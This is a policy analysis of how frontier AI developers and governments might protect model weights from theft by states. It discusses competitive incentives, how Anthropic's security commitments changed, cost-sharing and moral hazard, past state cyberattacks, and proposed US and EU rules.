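No developer appears to have published a measurement of the slowdown. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) describes how the company built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security and ran work on them to test how much the security reduced productivity. The October 2026 update gives no result. The one-month delay in the earlier calculation, which cost Anthropic about $340 million of profit a month, is therefore still an assumption.

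### Reasons to lock down anyway

Some customers reward security. Cloud companies that serve US federal agencies have to meet the government's security requirements, and Mitch and colleagues consider extending that scheme to AI developers. They warn that very strict conditions could put developers off, since nobody has to sell to the government. Customers mostly care about their own data, so they probably pay for enough security to stop ordinary criminals but much less of what it takes to stop a state.

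A second reason is that theft can wipe out the lead a developer hoped to gain by moving fast, as Aschenbrenner stresses in *Lock Down the Labs*. Ladish accepts that companies have real incentives to protect such valuable property, and thinks these might get them to level 3, or in some cases level 4, but not to level 5.

A developer's incentive to protect its models may grow as it gets close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues designed level 5 mainly for a developer at that stage, when its best models would be worth more inside the company than on sale. Isolating those models would then sacrifice few sales, and their theft would do far more damage than it would now. But each week of research lost to security measures would also do more harm, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

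Competitors also cooperate on security. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, for contributing to the draft standard. Preparing together is easy because the restrictions that slow research don't take effect until a developer decides to switch them on. The developer then faces the same choice as in the game.

### What became of the commitments

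Developers have published security commitments since 2023, and Anthropic's are the easiest to check because it keeps a public record of changes. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and *Previous goals* (2026) and, for the second row, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

| Commitment | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Apply a set of protections called ASL-3, including security for the weights, to models that could help novices make biological or chemical weapons | Did so in May 2025, after narrowing the security standard |
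| Pause if it can't put the required protections in place before its models reach the next level of danger | Dropped the commitment in February 2026 |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects by 1 April 2026 | Started two |
| List what an isolated network would need, with first estimates of cost and time, by 15 May 2026 | Moved the date to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" the goal |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an answer, by 30 September 2026 | Built it |
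| Make most of a long list of general security improvements by 1 July 2027 | Still has time |

Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it announced the new protections. The standard had left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it left out all sophisticated insiders and everyone a state had compromised. Anthropic said the main danger was large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from tricking the model than from stealing it. That argument is reasonable for novices with biological weapons, but it doesn't address espionage, because recruiting employees is one of the main things spies do.

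The isolated-network project is a poor example of racing, because Anthropic postponed it to work on more immediate security improvements. It later put the physical security part aside for other work. By May 2026 the company also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. That is several months before the July deadline for its general improvements, so Anthropic could meet every remaining deadline and still finish these improvements too late.

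Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 is the best evidence that competition weakens commitments, because the company gave competition as a reason. In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had put ASL-3 in place "at reasonable costs", but that higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It argues in the policy that if one developer paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now recommends security at about RAND's level 4 to the whole industry for more dangerous models, but doesn't promise to provide it alone.

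Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders consider this a broken commitment. He finds the Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, oversimplified but not wrong. The staff member who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing in part that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. Both accounts concern what Anthropic promises. Its defences seem to have improved over the same period, and the company wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, where it would pause while less careful rivals went ahead.

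Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models when it is clearly ahead, and when it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe. In the first game, the second kind of promise could solve the problem. If B is sure that A will lock down exactly when B does, B is choosing between $9 billion and $6 billion. But this works only if A can see whether B has locked down, and outsiders can rarely tell how good a company's security is.

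Brundage notes that the 2025 policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic's at the time, allowed weaker safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds that frontier developers' security plans for higher-risk models are vague or missing, and uses OpenAI as its example. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has kept a promise that doesn't specify what the developer will do.

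### Foreign developers

If a rule bound all American developers, neither company would lose $3 billion to the other by locking down alone, but the rule wouldn't slow foreign competitors. A company such as China's DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, has no reason to slow its research to protect them. If foreign developers took $3 billion from each American company while both were locked down, the two would earn $6 billion each, no more than if neither had locked down.

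Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could give developers in China this kind of advantage, but Brundage expects that better security would on the whole help the United States keep its lead despite the delays. Who is right depends largely on how much foreign developers rely on what they take from American ones. If they rely on it heavily, stricter security would slow them as well as the American developers.

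In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Brundage also suggests that the United States and China could agree on a minimum level of security for the five to ten most capable AI projects. Both countries would benefit if terrorists and smaller states couldn't steal these projects' models, but they would find it harder to agree on security strong enough to keep out each other's spies.

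## Who should defend companies against states

People expect a company to lock its doors but not to shoot down a foreign missile. Espionage by a foreign government falls somewhere in between, and people disagree about whether the state should stop it, the company should, or they should divide the work.

### Public good or private duty

A public good, such as national defence, is something that people can enjoy without paying for it and that doesn't run out as more people use it. No company could sell national defence, because people who refused to pay would be as safe as those who paid, so governments fund it from taxes. On one view, protecting a company from a foreign intelligence service is part of national defence, and no firm should have to match such a service alone.

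*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) comes close to this position. Arnold, a political scientist, compares leading AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and calls it "a recipe for failure" to ask commercial companies to defend themselves against a determined state. For the riskiest models, he wants government-audited data centres, federal vetting of staff, and a classification system that treats the models as state secrets, with the government sharing the cost.

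The public-good argument fits some defences better than others. If the threat of retaliation discourages a state from attacking American companies, it protects them all, including those that contribute nothing, but a guard outside a server room protects only that room. A theft from the room might harm the whole country, but so might sabotage at a chemical plant, and the US government required high-risk chemical plants to secure themselves until its legal authority to do so lapsed in 2023.

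The opposing view is that whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost should be responsible for it, and that this is usually the company. A developer decides who can access the weights and what software runs near them, and it earns the profits. Moore describes a related argument by the legal scholars Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner for making internet providers liable for attacks that pass through their networks. Their argument applies when the law can't reach the attacker, or when the people at risk can't negotiate a contract with the company. The company must also be well placed to stop the attack, and liability must make it count losses it now ignores. These conditions fit an AI developer facing a foreign intelligence service at least as well as they fit an internet provider.

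American nuclear regulation requires plant operators to have armed guards who can repel a defined group of saboteurs, but 10 CFR 50.13 exempts them from protecting their plants against attack by a foreign government. This divides responsibility for defense according to who the attacker is, which a company often can't tell when someone breaks into its computers. Microsoft's old signing key would have worked just as well for a criminal as for a state. For computer systems, it makes more sense to divide responsibility by task.

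### Costs, powers and benefits

The table shows who can do some of these tasks most cheaply, or has the powers they require.

| Task | Best placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing old keys and restricting access to the weights | Developer | It runs the systems and knows who needs access |
| Checking whether a job applicant works for a foreign service | Government | It holds the intelligence files |
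| Warning of a planned attack | Government | It can spy on the attackers |
| Research on secure chips and buildings | Both | Every developer would benefit, so none wants to pay for all of it |
| Sanctions, criminal charges and retaliation | Government | Companies lack the legal power |

A developer can't fully defend itself against a state, however much it spends. It can buy ordinary background checks, but it can't search intelligence files, and US law forbids it from breaking into an attacker's computers, even to recover what the attacker stole. The government can't fully protect the developer either without taking over its systems, because failures like Microsoft's happen inside the company.

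Dividing the cost according to who benefits is harder. If the government pays a share of every dollar a firm spends on security, then in the Gordon-Loeb model the firm will choose the best budget for society when that share is γ/(1 + γ), where γ is the externality ratio. The share is 50 per cent at γ = 1 and 93 per cent at γ = 14, the ratio from the basic estimates for a stolen model. The estimates of γ in that calculation range from 0.4 to about 1,400, which gives shares from 29 to 99.9 per cent.

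A law could require the same budget at the developer's expense, so even a very high share wouldn't prove that taxpayers ought to pay. A subsidy makes dangerous models cheaper to build, while a requirement makes developers consider the cost of guarding them before building them. People who think developers chose to create the risk will prefer the requirement, but those who think the attacker's real target is the country have a reason to prefer the subsidy. The government also benefits as a customer. Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), points out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that US national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they don't own.

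### Moral hazard

Public protection can also lead firms to spend less on their own security. This is another form of the moral hazard that made British banks careless about cash machine fraud. How much it matters depends on the kind of help. The firm in the Gordon-Loeb example faces a 40 per cent chance of an attack that would cost it $1 million if it succeeded. The table shows how the firm would respond to each kind of help.

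| Public help | Firm's budget | Chance that an attack succeeds | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | 40% | 16% |
| Deterrence halves the chance of an attack | $13,100 | 57% | 11% |
| The government repays half of the firm's loss | $13,100 | 57% | 23% |
| Intelligence doubles the protection each dollar buys | $63,100 | 28% | 11% |
| Deterrence, with a rule that the firm keeps its old budget | $60,000 | 40% | 8% |

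With deterrence, the firm cuts its security budget by more than three-quarters, which cancels about two-fifths of the reduction in breaches that deterrence would otherwise bring. The cut makes some sense for the firm, because it saves about $47,000 and deterrence has reduced the danger it faces, but the firm doesn't count what outsiders lose.

Compensation leads to the same cut in the firm's security spending but doesn't make attacks rarer, so breaches become more common than with no help. Intelligence about where attackers get in makes the firm's own spending more effective, and in this case the firm spends slightly more. A firm whose spending already worked very well might cut its budget instead, but it would still end up safer.

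A government can prevent such cuts by helping only firms that maintain a minimum level of security. This works for vetting and intelligence, which the government can withhold, but it doesn't work well for deterrence, because the government would have to announce that it would ignore attacks on careless companies. After a theft that harmed the whole country, it would have strong reasons to break that promise.

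### Google and Sony Pictures

On 12 January 2010, Google announced that it had lost intellectual property in an attack from China that had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. The US Secretary of State, Hillary Clinton, asked the Chinese government for an explanation and later that month called publicly for an investigation. China denied responsibility. In February, the Washington Post reported that Google was arranging for the NSA to help it analyse the attack. The United States announced no sanctions or criminal charges over the attack. Google took the most expensive step itself when it stopped censoring its Chinese search results and moved the service to Hong Kong, giving up much of its search business in mainland China.

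The government did more for Sony Pictures. In November 2014, attackers destroyed the film studio's data, published its private emails, and later demanded that it withdraw a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. On 19 December, the FBI publicly blamed the North Korean government, and President Obama promised a proportional response. Two weeks later, he authorised new sanctions, which the Treasury applied to three North Korean organisations and ten people. In 2018, the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, but could not arrest him.

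In both cases, the government used powers that the companies lacked, but it acted after the damage and left them to bear most of their own losses. Such help gives companies little reason to neglect their defences, but it may not deter attackers much. The charges against Park also covered the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank and the 2017 WannaCry attack, both after the sanctions. The group that investigators linked to the attack on Google went on to read the email of Microsoft's customers in 2023. The sanctions may still have prevented other attacks, but nobody can count the attacks that a state decided against.

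The Sony attack was public and destructive, so the government was under pressure to respond. A quiet theft of model weights would be more like the attack on Google.

### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues at RAND set out the arguments for and against government involvement in securing frontier AI. Developers already have the money, expertise and commercial incentive to protect their property, and several have published security commitments. But competition may push them to cut corners on security, and their commitments follow different standards and take effect at different levels of danger. Some may not accept that the danger exists. In 2023, Meta's chief AI scientist called fears that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Mitch and colleagues conclude that the right policy depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become, which is hard to assess because no security failure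 has yet shown how much harm could follow.

They compare four models of governance:

| Model | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law makes developers of high-risk models defend them, including against states | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet security standards before federal agencies can use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
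| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and lists the developers that meet them | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers choose their own measures, and the government offers intelligence, staff vetting and test attacks | Low | Low | Low |

Under the government-enforced model, a new institute in the Commerce Department would sort models into tiers by the computing power used to train them. It would inspect developers, have government teams try to break in, and protect whistleblowers. It could fine a developer or suspend its operations.

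The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Models expected to provide more security generally impose a heavier burden, so the comparison doesn't show that one model is best for everyone. Mitch and colleagues think government standards may be justified if AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter arrangements may be enough otherwise. They spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers, who would know most about how heavy the burden is.

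They also lacked the data to establish which existing schemes produce the best security, but they did find several ways in which such schemes fail:

- The electricity industry's voluntary standards had no force behind them, and some companies didn't fully comply. Congress allowed penalties in 2005.
- The office that enforces health data rules lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, leaving only 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose.
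- Officials left the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade.
- Some of the scanning tools that certify security for payment card data missed known flaws.

A "high" rating for government standards therefore applies to a scheme with enough staff and up-to-date rules. An AI regulator would have an easier job than a hospital regulator in one respect, because there are only a few frontier developers but thousands of hospitals.

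### Matching policies to causes

Firms underspend for several reasons, and a policy that corrects one of them may do nothing about another.

| Cause of underspending | Policy that addresses it | Main weakness against states |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders bear much of the loss | Requirements, liability or subsidies | Depends on the policy, as explained below |
| One firm's weakness endangers others | A minimum requirement for all of them | Small firms may struggle to meet it |
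| Buyers and investors can't see security | Audits and disclosure | Details can help attackers |
| The firm underestimates its own risk | Shared intelligence | The firm still ignores outsiders' losses |
| A firm that slows down loses to its rivals | A requirement that binds all of them at once | It doesn't bind foreign rivals |

Requirements apply before an attack and liability applies after it. Moore cites legal research that found the two work best together. Requirements work badly when the regulator doesn't know how much harm is possible or what the minimum should be, and liability works badly when courts often fail to hold firms responsible or when firms can't pay. Moore thought in 2010 that all these problems were common in cybersecurity.

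The problems with regulation and liability are worse for model weights. RAND's experts disagreed about whether the measures for its top security levels would work, so a regulator could easily require the wrong ones. A developer can't be held liable for a theft that nobody discovers, and limited liability caps what shareholders can lose after a catastrophe. A regulator can avoid some of these mistakes by starting with measures whose value is less disputed, such as storing the weights centrally. It could wait to require the expensive measures until research shows which of them stop a capable state.

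Subsidies don't require anyone to prove who caused a loss, but someone has to decide what counts as security. If the government pays 93 per cent of the bill, a developer has a strong reason to describe ordinary computer upgrades as security and little reason to look for a good price. Subsidies are probably safest for things the government can inspect, such as buildings, or for research whose results every developer can use.

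Sharing intelligence is the easiest policy for developers to accept. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that it should strengthen existing channels for sharing intelligence before creating new ones. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already share information about threats and vulnerabilities. He asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell one another under antitrust and export law, and on when the government might have to publish what companies tell it in confidence. Both requests seem reasonable, but a developer that knows exactly who is trying to steal from it may still decide that the theft would cost its owners less than the defences would.

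Moore favours disclosure because it makes neglect embarrassing and gives other firms information they need. One study found that reports of identity theft fell by a small but statistically significant amount after US states required firms to notify people whose data had been stolen. That study measured harm to individuals, who can watch their accounts once they know about a breach. The public can't take similar precautions against a stolen AI model. But software makers, banks and hospitals might repair some weaknesses sooner if they knew about the theft, so there is still a case for telling the government quickly and letting it warn them.

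Insurance could reward careful firms with lower premiums, but Moore found in 2010 that insurers based premiums on factors such as a firm's size, not its security. State attacks are especially hard to insure because one attack can hit thousands of customers at once. Merck's insurers refused to pay for about $1.4 billion in losses from NotPetya, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. By then, Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. That exclusion might not cover a quiet theft of model weights. Even if it did, the developer would regain a reason to prevent only its own losses, not those of outsiders.

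### US policy in late 2026

American policy relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

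The order is mostly about what AI models can do to other people's computers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) deals directly with protecting developers. It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, help vetting staff, practice attacks, better security for data centres, and research that companies can't do alone. The government may also offer technical support like that given to defence contractors.

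This list closely matches the tasks the government is best placed to do. But the memorandum doesn't require a company to accept the help, or to reach a minimum level of security in return. A developer that refuses stays as exposed as before, and one that accepts can spend less on its own defences. The partnerships also depend on available funds. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service notes that the executive order also relies on existing budgets and leaves gaps if major developers stay out.

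The order may be less voluntary in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting system "de facto" licensing. As of mid-October, the administration hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

Some members of Congress want binding rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, would classify theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them as a critical safety incident. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports, write rules, and license the organisations that check developers. The government would then learn of thefts it might otherwise never hear about. But a duty to report also makes discovering a theft more burdensome for developers, who already have less reason to look for thefts than to prevent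 them. Congress could correct this by requiring developers to monitor their systems and having the licensed organisations confirm that they do.

ArcaMax reported that a related draft bill would have required developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, with fines of up to $1 million a day, or about $30 million a month, for breaking its safety requirements. By the earlier estimate, a one-month delay in new models could cost Anthropic about $340 million of profit a month, so a fine of this size alone might not persuade a developer to accept security that slowed it down.

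Other bills deal with narrower problems. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October proposal for guidance on countering foreign distillation of American models. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

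Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the infrastructure they run on. From August 2026, the Act as adopted in 2024 allows the European Commission to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, the limit would be about $2 billion. But "adequate" is vague. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to specify which attackers they defend against. The list must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects, but the code doesn't name states. A European developer could therefore try to argue that stopping the most capable states isn't its job.

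### Cost, small entrants and state control

Security rules are hardest on small companies because many of the costs don't shrink with the company. If an isolated network and its staff cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a developer that earns $100 million a year. Mitch and colleagues report that many firms with fewer than 50 employees see the security rules for US defence contractors as a serious barrier, and that some stay out of defence work.

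The FRONTIER Act's sponsors try to avoid this by basing its requirements on the developer's size. That makes sense if small developers have less dangerous models. But if a small developer catches up with the leaders, a state could steal a similar model from the company with the lightest obligations. Rules based on what a model can do would close that gap. The government could also offer small developers shared secure data centres or help with the cost.

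The objection about state control is more serious, because a government that protects a company also gains power over it. A senior NSA official said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to all AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the June export restrictions on two Anthropic models applied even to the company's own foreign employees inside the United States. Arnold's proposal to treat the riskiest models and the methods behind them as state secrets would go further, since officials could decide who may work on them and what researchers may publish. The secrecy would also make abuses harder for outsiders to discover.

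Governments can lose secrets too. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Officials privately blamed China. If AI developers' staff go through federal vetting, their records will become a similar target. Spies could also steal unreleased models from any agency that receives copies.

Both dangers are smaller if the government inspects a developer's defences without taking its models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies and notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in weapons factories. Examiners would need to see records, enter buildings and test the security, but wouldn't need a copy of the weights.
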